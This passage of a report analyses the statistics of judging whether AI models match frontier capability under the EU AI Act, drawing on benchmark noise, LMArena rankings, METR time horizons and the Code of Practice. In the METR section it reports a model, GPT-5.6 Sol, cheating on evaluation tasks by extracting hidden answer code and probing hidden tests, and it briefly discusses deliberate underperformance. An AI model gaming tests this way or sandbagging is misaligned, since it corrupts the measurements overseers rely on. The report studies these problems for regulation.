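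Swaps happen mostly between models with similar scores. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyse tables of data, shows mathematically that as benchmarks grow, the remaining disagreement between two rankings comes mainly from the pairs with the smallest gaps. Those are the pairs that matter here, because a threshold has to separate two models with neighbouring scores.

The noise levels also need context. Hobbhahn and colleagues call them big perturbations. But independent noise of 2.5 points on each of the four tests moves the combined score by 0.13, the same as GPT-4o's standard error from a single run. Their mildest test is therefore about as noisy as an ordinary measurement. Noise of that size would reverse GPT-4o and Mistral Large about 39% of the time, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about 26% of the time, even though tau for the whole ranking is 0.97. (Real sampling noise would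 reverse them somewhat less often, because models that answer the same questions share part of it.)

Another check removed one benchmark at a time, and tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Again, tau doesn't show what happens at the line. GPT-4o leads Mistral Large on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval but trails it by eight points on MATH-level-5. If the weights of the remaining benchmarks stay the same, removing any one of the three on which GPT-4o leads puts Mistral Large ahead. Recomputing the weights could change this, since two of Mistral Large's resulting leads would be tiny. Removing two benchmarks lowered tau to between 0.80 and 0.88. Mistral Large's classification depends on which benchmarks a committee chooses, and adding questions to the same four benchmarks would not change that.

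They also removed models at random and recomputed the weights. Tau stayed above 0.97 with 13 models left and was 0.81 with only three. This is good evidence that the weights do not depend much on any particular model, but it does not measure the noise in a candidate's own score.

### Why the highest recorded score is too high

GPT-4o was an arbitrary choice of reference model. Article 3(64) refers to "the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models, so a regulator might instead use the highest score on record. This would bias the reference score upward, because the top-scoring model is usually both highly capable and helped by chance error in its measured score.

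Suppose eleven equally capable models take the same test. Their scores differ only by chance, so each is equally likely to come first. If a regulator compares one model with the best of the other ten, that model has only a one in eleven chance (9%) of reaching their top score, ignoring ties. It would have a 50% chance against a single reference model chosen in advance. The chance of matching the best competitor falls as the number of equally capable models grows. If the regulator applied the rule to all eleven, it would find that exactly one matches the frontier.

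The bias grows with the noise. The best of ten independent, equally noisy scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The combined score has a standard error of 0.13, so the bias is 0.20. If the models answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the bias falls to 0.14, which is still nearly three times the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large (the present author's calculation).

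*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives an extreme example. A program that guesses the outcome of 20 coin flips has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. If 1,000 such programs enter a competition, the chance that at least one of them does so is 18%. That program would look like a good predictor, but it would be expected to do no better than chance on new coin flips. The paper shows that the highest observed score overestimates how well the best entrant will do on new data, even if nobody has cheated or tuned a program to the test.

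Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on real leaderboards. They drew 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks, with repeats allowed, from the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and ranked all 173 entries on each sample. They averaged how far the winner's sample score exceeded its score on the full test, then scaled that average down to the noise level of the full benchmark. By this estimate, the 79.2% score shared by the two leaders was 0.90 points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.90 points.

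The correction is larger on smaller tests. It was 3.07 points for a customer-service test and 3.86 points for an instruction-following test. Both have 50 tasks, as does the proposed SWE-bench subset.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the top-scoring model on one half and scored it again on the other. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction can be too large when the real differences between models are about the same size as the noise. It also accounts only for the choice of tasks, so luck in a single run could still inflate the top score.

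The proposal of Hobbhahn and colleagues could produce the opposite bias. They want the threshold to separate the least capable of the "most advanced" models from the most capable model outside that group. If the regulator uses the lowest score in a group of equally capable models, that score is probably too low. An eleventh model that is just as good as the other ten will outscore the lowest of them ten times out of eleven. The plural "models" in the definition therefore affects the direction of the error as well as the level of the threshold, because a highest-score rule excludes too many equally capable models, while a lowest-score rule includes candidates that are somewhat weaker.

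Either bias largely disappears if the regulator chooses the reference model, tests it again on new questions, and uses only the new result as the threshold. Rerunning the model on the old questions would remove only the luck that came from the runs. If the regulator keeps the old score, the threshold can never fall, and a lucky result stands until another model beats it, possibly also by luck.

### The case for a plain number

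Despite these faults, a point-estimate rule has advantages. A provider can run public benchmarks, put four numbers into a formula and know the answer the same day. The regulator can check it by running the same tests. Nobody has to choose a parity margin or a confidence level, or defend a choice such as 95% in court. A company planning a release knows the published threshold in advance, until the regulator next updates it. The compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is just as sharp, even though a model slightly above it is hardly more dangerous than one slightly below.

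Test length also matters less than under the overlapping-intervals reading. If one reference model is chosen in advance, an equally capable candidate has an even chance of reaching the threshold, whether the test has 50 questions or 5,000.

Of the 32 models compared with GPT-4o, 27 scored far enough from the threshold that sampling error does not change their classification. A much more elaborate method would have given the regulator the same verdicts, apart from the failed runs, which no statistical rule would have corrected.

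The other five are the cases a regulator would have to argue about. A provider whose model is far ahead of the reference has little to contest, and one whose model is far behind has an easy rebuttal. Disputes will come from models near the threshold, where the rule's result depends largely on chance but looks as definite as anywhere else. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities. The combined score may well meet that standard across the whole range of models, but it does not when two scores are 0.05 apart.

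Providers near the line can also influence the result. If a provider carried out the whole three-run procedure five times and reported the lowest score, then with the two levels of run-to-run noise used above, the expected score would fall by 0.04 to 0.07, as much as the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o (the present author's calculation). Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several responses to deliberate underperformance, including giving the regulator's result precedence if it is "substantially better" than the provider's with the same method. That rule is sensible, but a regulator would need an error bar to judge whether a difference of 0.07 is substantial.

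A wrong classification could also change how thoroughly a model is tested for danger. In a companion report, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend limiting the more rigorous and costly safety evaluations to models that reach a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. A model that missed such a threshold by four GPQA questions could avoid those evaluations.

The regulator could fix part of this without changing the formula. It could publish a standard error with every score, keep the reference model's answers so that candidates can be compared with it question by question, and set a band around the threshold within which the score alone does not decide the case. The 27 clear cases would take no longer to decide. For Mistral Large and the other four, the regulator would at least know that it had not yet measured the difference its decision depends on.

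## LMArena rankings and METR time horizons: the overlapping-intervals reading

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by users' votes. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, estimates the length of the tasks each model can complete. Both publish a confidence interval with every result, so a regulator could apply the overlapping-intervals reading to either one and say that a model matches the frontier if its interval overlaps the reference model's.

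### How votes become ranks

On LMArena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and it ignores any vote cast after the reveal, according to Contrary Research.

A Bradley–Terry model, which treats each vote as a match between two players, turns the votes into scores. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess ratings, the formula is

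P(users prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400))

where S_A and S_B are the two models' scores. The site looks for the set of scores that makes the actual votes most probable. Two models with equal scores should each win half of their matches, and a model with a 50-point lead should win 57%. Only differences between scores matter, so the site has to fix one model's score arbitrarily. It gave an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, 1,114 points, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) explains.

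Arena's scores measure what users prefer, which is related to capability but not the same thing, and some preferences have little to do with the answers. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in these votes: users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit. Without those terms, the extra votes would have narrowed the intervals around slightly wrong scores.

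LMArena used to calculate its intervals by bootstrapping. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes the switch to a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation. In the example output of *Arena-Rank*, the site's open-source ranking code, each interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

In November 2025, as LMArena's blog records, the site changed how it ranks models. Every model now has a unique "raw rank", which depends only on its score, and a "rank spread", which depends on the intervals. Arena defines the two ends of the spread as follows:

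Best rank of M = 1 + number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end

Worst rank of M = 1 + number of models whose upper end is above M's lower end

The table shows the top four models in one view of Arena's leaderboard from November 2026.

| Raw rank | Company | Score | 95% interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1550 | 1537–1563 | 3,309 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1547 | 1540–1554 | 15,792 | 1–3 |
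| 3 | Meta | 1533 | 1525–1541 | 9,426 | 1–7 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1526 | 1518–1534 | 11,852 | 3–11 |

The two Google models are statistically indistinguishable. Their scores differ by 3 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 7.5. (The calculations on Arena's scores are this report's own and treat the models' errors as independent.) Meta's model also counts as tied with both, because its interval reaches up to 1541 and overlaps theirs.

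Arena's definition of a tie is looser than overlapping confidence intervals, because it counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The leading Google model and Anthropic's model could each be third, so their rank spreads overlap even though their confidence intervals don't. The leader would be third if the other Google model and Meta's model were both really better than it, and Anthropic's model would be third if it were really better than Meta's. Neither case would make Anthropic's model as good as the leader. Taken literally, the definition also ties the second-ranked model (1547 ± 7) with the sixth (1522 ± 4), which is about six standard errors behind. A regulator who borrowed the method would do better to compare the confidence intervals themselves.

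### A handful of votes and a choice of variants

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* tests whether removing a small share of the existing votes, such as 1%, could change the order of the ranking. This is different from estimating how much the scores would vary with new votes. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the scores to find the most influential ones. The paper reports that removing just a handful of votes can change the top of the ranking.

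The November leaderboard shows why removing so few votes is enough. The top model has only 3,309 votes. If it had an even chance in each match, removing one of its wins would lower its score by about 0.1 points, so removing about 30 would drop it from first place. Those 30 votes are less than 0.01% of all votes involving the top 20 models. Lifting a model above one that is clearly better requires removing more votes. For example, moving Meta's model above the second Google model would require removing about 380 of the Meta model's losses.

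These are worst cases, because the votes removed are the ones that affect the ranking most. Removing 30 random votes would hardly matter. The result therefore shows the risk of manipulation and of relying on first place more than it measures ordinary noise. When two models are only 3 points apart, the intervals already show that their order is uncertain.

In 2025, critics objected that companies could test several private variants of a model on LMArena and release only the best one. This produces the same upward bias as taking the highest score on record. A model with about 3,000 votes has a standard error of 6.6 points, so the best of ten equally good variants would score about 10 points too high on average, close to the 11 points that separate fourth place from ninth on the November leaderboard. The bias would disappear if the site scored the chosen variant only on new votes.

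Under its policy, LMArena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help them improve the models. Developers can then train on the kind of prompts that Arena users write, which may raise a model's score there more than its ability elsewhere. The policy also provides for reweighting votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores. Reweighting corrects for unequal numbers of votes, but not for a company choosing the variant that scored highest by luck.

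### METR's time horizons

METR's measure is closer to what the AI Act means by capability, because models have to complete tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert needs, so a four-hour horizon does not mean the model works for four hours. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

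In a March post on its statistical methods, METR (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks several times and finds the h and β that fit the results best.

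The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, so they are not independent. To calculate the interval, METR draws a random sample of families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, with repeats allowed at each stage. It does this many times, refitting the curve each time, and reports the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval therefore reflects both the choice of tasks and run-to-run noise. But METR calculates it separately for each model, so the published intervals don't show how correlated two models' errors are.

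The table shows some of the results that METR (2026) published in January.

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 58–170 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 | 32–106 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fit that had made the curves too shallow, which raised the estimated time horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those estimates by up to 20%.

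### Comparing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon 50% longer than GPT-5's. A test of whether this could be chance works best with ratios, because the intervals are lopsided in minutes. The interval for Opus runs from 150 minutes below the estimate to 409 minutes above it, but the two sides are much more alike as ratios: the estimate is 1.9 times the lower end, and the upper end is 2.3 times the estimate. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so the usual formulas apply.

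On the log scale, each standard error is ln(upper end / lower end) / 3.92, which gives 0.36 for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Opus. The difference between the models is ln(320/214), or 0.40. If the errors are independent, its standard error is √(0.36² + 0.37²), or 0.52, so the difference is only 0.8 standard errors. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.54 to 4.1, meaning that the true horizon of Opus could be about half as long as GPT-5's or four times as long. (The calculations on METR's horizons are the present author's.)

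Assuming that the two models' errors are independent makes the interval for the ratio too wide, because both models attempted the same tasks and so share part of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to 0.73–3.1. The difference would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.84.

METR could find out by drawing the same sample of tasks for both models each time and calculating the ratio directly. In a January post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) expects the error bars for such comparisons to be only "a bit smaller". The post's writer, a main author of METR's original paper, adds that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best. A regulator applying Article 3(64) might have to care, since a model just below the frontier is the hard case.

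The choice of tasks can also change the size of the gap. On METR's previous set of 170 tasks, Opus had a horizon of 289 minutes and GPT-5 had 138, a ratio of 2.1. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of Opus by 11%, so the ratio fell to 1.5.

These intervals are also wide compared with the pace of progress. The upper end for Opus is 4.3 times the lower end, or about 2.1 doublings. METR estimated in January that the longest horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the interval covers six to nine months of progress at the frontier, so a model could be more than half a year behind and still have a horizon inside it.

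### Models near the limits of the test

METR's intervals become less informative as models improve, because the test has few tasks that are hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. It found that most such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that the longest tasks are probably shorter than it assumed.

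With so few long tasks, results on short ones can affect the horizon in unexpected ways. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more success on very long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. METR also found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon by 40%. It notes that estimates generally stay within the published intervals under reasonable changes to the method, but mainly because those intervals are so wide.

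GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, caused a different problem. The model often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and on others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

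| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

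If GPT-5.6 Sol were the reference model, which models match it would depend on how METR scores cheating attempts. When they count as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence interval starts at 5 hours. GPT-5, which METR first measured in August 2025, would then match because its interval extends to 8 hours. When METR discards the cheating attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol's interval starts at 13 hours, above the upper ends of the intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so neither would match. The confidence intervals do not account for this choice of scoring rule.

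METR's public tracker lacks newer models. As of its 13 August 2026 update, the last model added was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May. That same day, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### What overlapping intervals hide

Even when the intervals are sound, checking whether they overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ. If the models have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of one score, because the two errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions at once. The difference is therefore significant at 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors. If the comparison is paired and the correlation is 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.96, half the distance that the overlap rule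 requires.

If the gap between two models is between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors, the overlap rule counts them as a match even though the data show a difference. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo notes that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equal.) The usual limit for significance is 0.05, so the overlap rule requires much stronger evidence of a difference than a standard test does. If the true gap is 3.92 standard errors, the overlap rule misses it half the time, while an ordinary unpaired test misses it about one time in five.

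In METR's January results, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 2.6 times as long as o3's. The difference is 2.2 standard errors even without pairing, which is statistically significant. The two models still match under the overlap rule, because o3's interval ends at 201 minutes and Opus's begins at 170.

A stronger example comes from METR's switch to new testing software, which it ran on the same tasks. o3's horizon was 94 minutes on the old software, with an interval of 49–171, and 78 minutes on the new software, with an interval of 39–150. The intervals overlap heavily, but when METR compared the scores task by task, o3 did significantly better on the old software. The intervals are wide mostly because of uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which doesn't affect a comparison on identical tasks.

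Arawjo points out that AI companies often plot one standard error on each side instead of a 95% interval. Those bars are about half as long, so comparing them can lead to the opposite mistake of seeing a difference where there is none. The bars of two equally good models would not overlap about 16% of the time (the present author's calculation, again assuming equal standard errors). A regulator who compared bars from company charts without checking what they showed could conclude that a model falls short when it does not.

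Checking whether 83% intervals overlap works when the two models' errors are equal and independent, because the intervals then stop overlapping almost exactly when the difference between the models becomes statistically significant. The check fails when one model has much more data than the other, or when both models answered the same questions. Calculating an interval for the difference avoids both problems and takes no more work.

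### Matches that do not carry over

If model A matches model B and B matches model C, then A should match C. Overlapping intervals do not guarantee this. In METR's table, the interval for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (32–106 minutes) overlaps the interval for o3 (74–201), which overlaps the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 (170–729). But the Sonnet and Opus intervals do not overlap, and Opus's time horizon is more than five times as long as Sonnet's.

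Longer chains are easy to find on Arena's leaderboard. Among the models ranked 1st, 3rd, 7th, 15th, 31st and 48th, each model's interval overlaps the next one's, although the last model is 69 points behind the first and should lose about 60% of matches against it. Three of the six, besides the leader, have fewer than 4,000 votes, and their wide intervals help produce these overlaps.

As a result, a regulator can't define "the most advanced models" as a group whose members all match one another without first deciding which model to start from. Comparing every model with one fixed reference avoids this problem, but the result still depends on which reference the regulator picks. On the November leaderboard, the intervals of the top three models all overlap. If the regulator picks either Google model as the reference, two other models match it. If it picks Meta's, six do, including four from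 Anthropic that match neither Google model.

### More data, fewer matches

The overlap rule also makes parity easier to find when testing is poor. The model ranked 23rd on Arena's leaderboard has 1500 points from 33,159 votes, with an interval of ±5 and a rank spread of 12–31. The model ranked 24th has 1499 points from 2,974 votes, with an interval of ±13 and a rank spread of 9–48. The lower-scoring model has the better possible rank because it has fewer votes and therefore a wider interval.

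The same gap can count as a match or not, depending on the number of votes. The second- and third-ranked models are 14 points apart and their intervals overlap. The models ranked 9th and 20th are also 14 points apart, at 1515 and 1501, but each has more than 65,000 votes and an interval of ±4, so their intervals do not overlap. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 14-point lead means winning 52% of head-to-head comparisons instead of 50%. Many people would call that a match, but with enough votes it will never count as one under the overlap rule.

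A model's status can therefore change even if the model does not, because its interval narrows as it collects votes. Arena's intervals are about ±13 points with 3,000 votes, ±7 with 16,000 and ±4 with 64,000. If two new models' true scores are 14 points apart, their intervals will usually overlap at first and separate once each model has about 16,000 votes. LMArena speeds this up near the top of the ranking by showing high-scoring and uncertain models more often. A provider's model could count as matching the frontier in its first week but not a few months later.

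METR's larger task set had a similar effect. On the old set, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 (110–1,268 minutes) overlapped that for Claude Sonnet 4 (38–132 minutes), even though Sonnet 4's horizon of 75 minutes was about a quarter as long as Opus 4.5's. METR then doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, and the lower end for Opus 4.5 rose to 170 minutes. Better testing should have this effect, but under the overlap rule it reduces the number of models counted as at the frontier. With a fixed parity margin, more data would reduce the risk of accepting a model that is too weak and of missing one that is close enough.

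### Correcting for many comparisons

Using a proper test for each pair of models, instead of checking whether their intervals overlap, brings back the false alarms that come with many comparisons. Arena ranks more than 300 models, which form over 45,000 pairs, so some differences will look significant by chance.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software that corrects for multiple comparisons. One of its methods is Holm's procedure, which limits the chance of any false alarm across all the comparisons. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With six comparisons, they multiply the smallest by six, the next by five, and so on, and stop at the first result above 0.05. That comparison and all later ones count as not significant.

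Here is the procedure for the top four models on Arena's leaderboard (the present author's calculation):

| Raw ranks compared | Gap (points) | Intervals overlap? | p-value | Multiplied by | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 21 | no | 0.0001 | 6 | yes |
| 1 and 4 | 24 | no | 0.002 | 5 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 14 | yes | 0.010 | 4 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 17 | yes | 0.029 | 3 | no |
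| 3 and 4 | 7 | yes | 0.23 | – | no |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | yes | 0.69 | – | no |

The overlap rule and the corrected test disagree about the second- and third-ranked models. Even after the correction, Google's second model is significantly ahead of Meta's. Google's first model has a larger lead over Meta's, but it is not significant because the model has so few votes. The corrected test is therefore not transitive either, a weakness shared by any rule based on detecting a difference.

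Chandrahas applied the same procedure to the published MMLU scores of nine models, which form 36 pairs. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Without the correction, each of the three would have been significant, with p-values between about 0.017 and 0.029 (calculated for this report). Chandrahas had only the total scores, so he used unpaired tests. He points out that paired tests would probably find more differences, so three is an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps.

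How much to correct for multiple comparisons depends on what the regulator is deciding. Ranking a whole leaderboard involves every pair of models, which is 465 pairs for 31 models. Comparing 30 candidates with one reference model involves only 30 comparisons. If the regulator is deciding about a single provider's model, correcting for the other 29 candidates would make that provider's result depend on how many competitors happened to be in the same round. It would be fairer to correct only for the comparisons within that case, such as several benchmarks or several attempts at the same test.

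If a rule treats "no significant difference" as a match, a stricter correction also produces more matches, because it makes differences harder to establish. Holm's procedure protects against wrongly declaring two models different. A regulator who is more worried about wrongly declaring them equal has to correct the non-inferiority tests instead, so that a weak model doesn't pass just because many candidates were tested.

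## The EU Code of Practice: "similarly safe" within a margin

Under the overlap rule, the size of the gap that still counts as a match depends on how much data the evaluator has. The defined-margin reading fixes that gap before the test. The EU's voluntary code for AI providers already has a rule roughly like this, but it does not specify a numerical margin.

Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers who sign the code can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, relieves a provider of some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared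 with a reference model, and part of that comparison relies on benchmark scores. The chapter covers only models that are already in the systemic-risk class, so it does not determine whether a model matches the frontier.

*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describes a typical case in which a company trains a large, a medium and a small model at once, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and it applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little left to do for those two.

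### The conditions

The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or biological weapons. A reference model must have been on the market before the chapter was published, or have passed a full risk assessment that the provider reported to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit. The provider must also know the model's design, abilities and safeguards well, which the chapter assumes is the case if the provider developed the model. Finally, there must be no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

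The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, its scores must be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The provider may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

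If the model qualifies, the provider need not have independent external evaluators test it for that risk, or give such evaluators free access after release. The provider also need not publish a summary of its report on the model. A model that qualifies for every identified risk is exempt from the six-monthly report updates that a provider's most capable models otherwise need. The provider still has to assess the risks itself and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or take on the full duties.

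### What "negligible" leaves open

Samwald and colleagues do not say how large a negligible margin is, what confidence level the provider must reach, or how many questions and runs it must use. The phrase is also ambiguous. A "margin of error" is usually half the width of a confidence interval, so the clause could mean that the measurement error must be tiny. It could also mean that the new model may score slightly higher than the reference. A lenient reader might require only that the new model's score not be significantly higher.

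Suppose a new model scores 78% on 200 questions and the reference model scores 76%, and that only one of the two is right on 16% of the questions. The paired 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.5 points below the reference to 7.5 points above it. (The calculations here and in later examples are this report's own and treat questions as independent.) The increase is not significant, so the new model passes on the lenient reading. It fails if the measurement error must be negligible, because an error of ±5.5 points is too large. It also fails if its score may exceed the reference by only one point.

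Like the overlap rule, the lenient reading rewards poor testing. Under the overlap rule, a short test can bring weaker models under the duties, but here it would help a provider avoid them.

Appendix 2's instruction to allow for measurement errors "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin" is a reason to reject the lenient reading. A provider could satisfy both phrases by setting a small permitted increase and requiring the upper confidence bound of the difference to stay below it. Noisier results would then make the requirement harder to meet. With a permitted increase of one point and a one-sided 95% bound, the new model would have to score at least 3.7 points below the reference on a 200-question test, or 0.5 points below on 2,000 questions. On 9,900 questions, it could score up to 0.3 points above. The chapter neither prescribes this method nor rules it out.

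Requiring the new model to pass "all" benchmarks also makes it harder to qualify. If two equally capable models take five unrelated benchmarks and the provider compares plain scores, the new model has about a 3% chance of scoring no higher than the other on all five, ignoring ties. With a margin that gives it an 80% chance of passing each benchmark, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising the chance of passing all five to 80% takes about 1.8 times as many questions on each benchmark. A model is therefore more likely to pass if the provider uses fewer benchmarks, and the chapter sets no minimum number.

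### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

The benchmarks must meet the chapter's general standard for model evaluations, which has three parts. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as is scientifically possible in the test setting. External validity means that the results are a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test setting. Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

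The glossary lists ways to demonstrate internal validity, including "large enough sample sizes", measuring statistical significance and power, and repeating evaluations under different conditions, such as different prompts. These address question-sampling variance, run-to-run variance and prompt sensitivity. But they are only examples and specify no numbers, so a provider and the AI Office could disagree about whether 200 questions are enough.

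Providers must also use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full abilities and to reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. This matters for the similarly-safe clause because a low score favours the provider. A set-up failure like the one that gave DeepSeek-R1 7.1% on GPQA Diamond would make a new model look safer than it is.

The provider's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples can reveal a broken set-up, but to check the comparison, the AI Office would need both models' results on every question. Most providers should already have these, since the reference model will usually be one of their own.

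### Guidance and use since 2025

The Commission's page on the Code links to general guidelines and to questions and answers, but it does not mention guidance on this clause. In July 2026 the Code's taskforce of signatories discussed a different type of comparison, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Some companies' frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses that apply when a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system, and the AI Office said providers should use these only in exceptional circumstances.

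The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, interprets the commitment on who in a company is responsible for managing risk and includes a detailed checklist for providers. A similar report on Appendix 2 could settle what "negligible" means.

METR (2025) offers a template with example wording for companies writing their own frameworks, including a section on similarly safe or safer models. Outsiders cannot easily tell which providers rely on the clause. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had outlined how its safety work fits the Code, but a provider whose model qualifies sends its justification to the AI Office and does not have to publish a summary.

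### Testing for a match

The test in Article 3(64) of the AI Act is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the frontier, so the direction of the comparison is reversed. The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, which is a third comparison. The table shows a suitable test for each rule. D is the candidate's score minus the reference model's, and m is the margin.

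| Rule | Claim about the candidate | The data support the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "match or exceed" | at most m points worse | lower bound of D is above −m |
| Code, "similarly safe or safer" | at most m points better | upper bound of D is below +m |
| Code, security exemption | worse than an open model | upper bound of D is below 0 |

The appropriate test for "match or exceed" is a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test would require the whole interval to lie between −m and +m, so a candidate much better than the reference would fail it despite meeting the law's "match or exceed" standard.

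In pattern A from the first fictional example, the candidate scored 72% and the reference model 76%. The earlier calculations used the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of passing a model that is worse by exactly the margin. Allowing a 5% chance, a common choice for one-sided tests, moves the lower bound from −9.5 to −8.6 points and gives an upper bound of +0.6. These data therefore show that the candidate is at most one point better than the reference, so it meets the Code's benchmark condition with a one-point margin. The candidate's low score supports that conclusion but counts against the claim that it matches the reference within five points, which the data do not show.

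### How many questions it takes to show a match

The power calculation for R1 and o1 gave the number of questions needed to detect a gap. To plan a non-inferiority test, the evaluator instead assumes how close the models really are and calculates how often the test would confirm it. The required number of questions is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × s² / (m − g)²

Here m is the margin, g is the candidate's true shortfall and s² is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question. For equally good models that each answer every question once, s² is the share of questions that only one of them gets right. The z terms are 1.645 for a one-sided 5% error rate and 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing.

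The next table assumes that the models are truly equal (g = 0). The paired column assumes that exactly one of the two models is right on 16% of the questions, as in pattern A. The unpaired column shows what the evaluator needs if it has only the total scores, assuming both are 75%.

| Margin (points) | Questions, paired | Questions, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 930 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 2,600 |
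| 1 | 9,900 | 23,200 |

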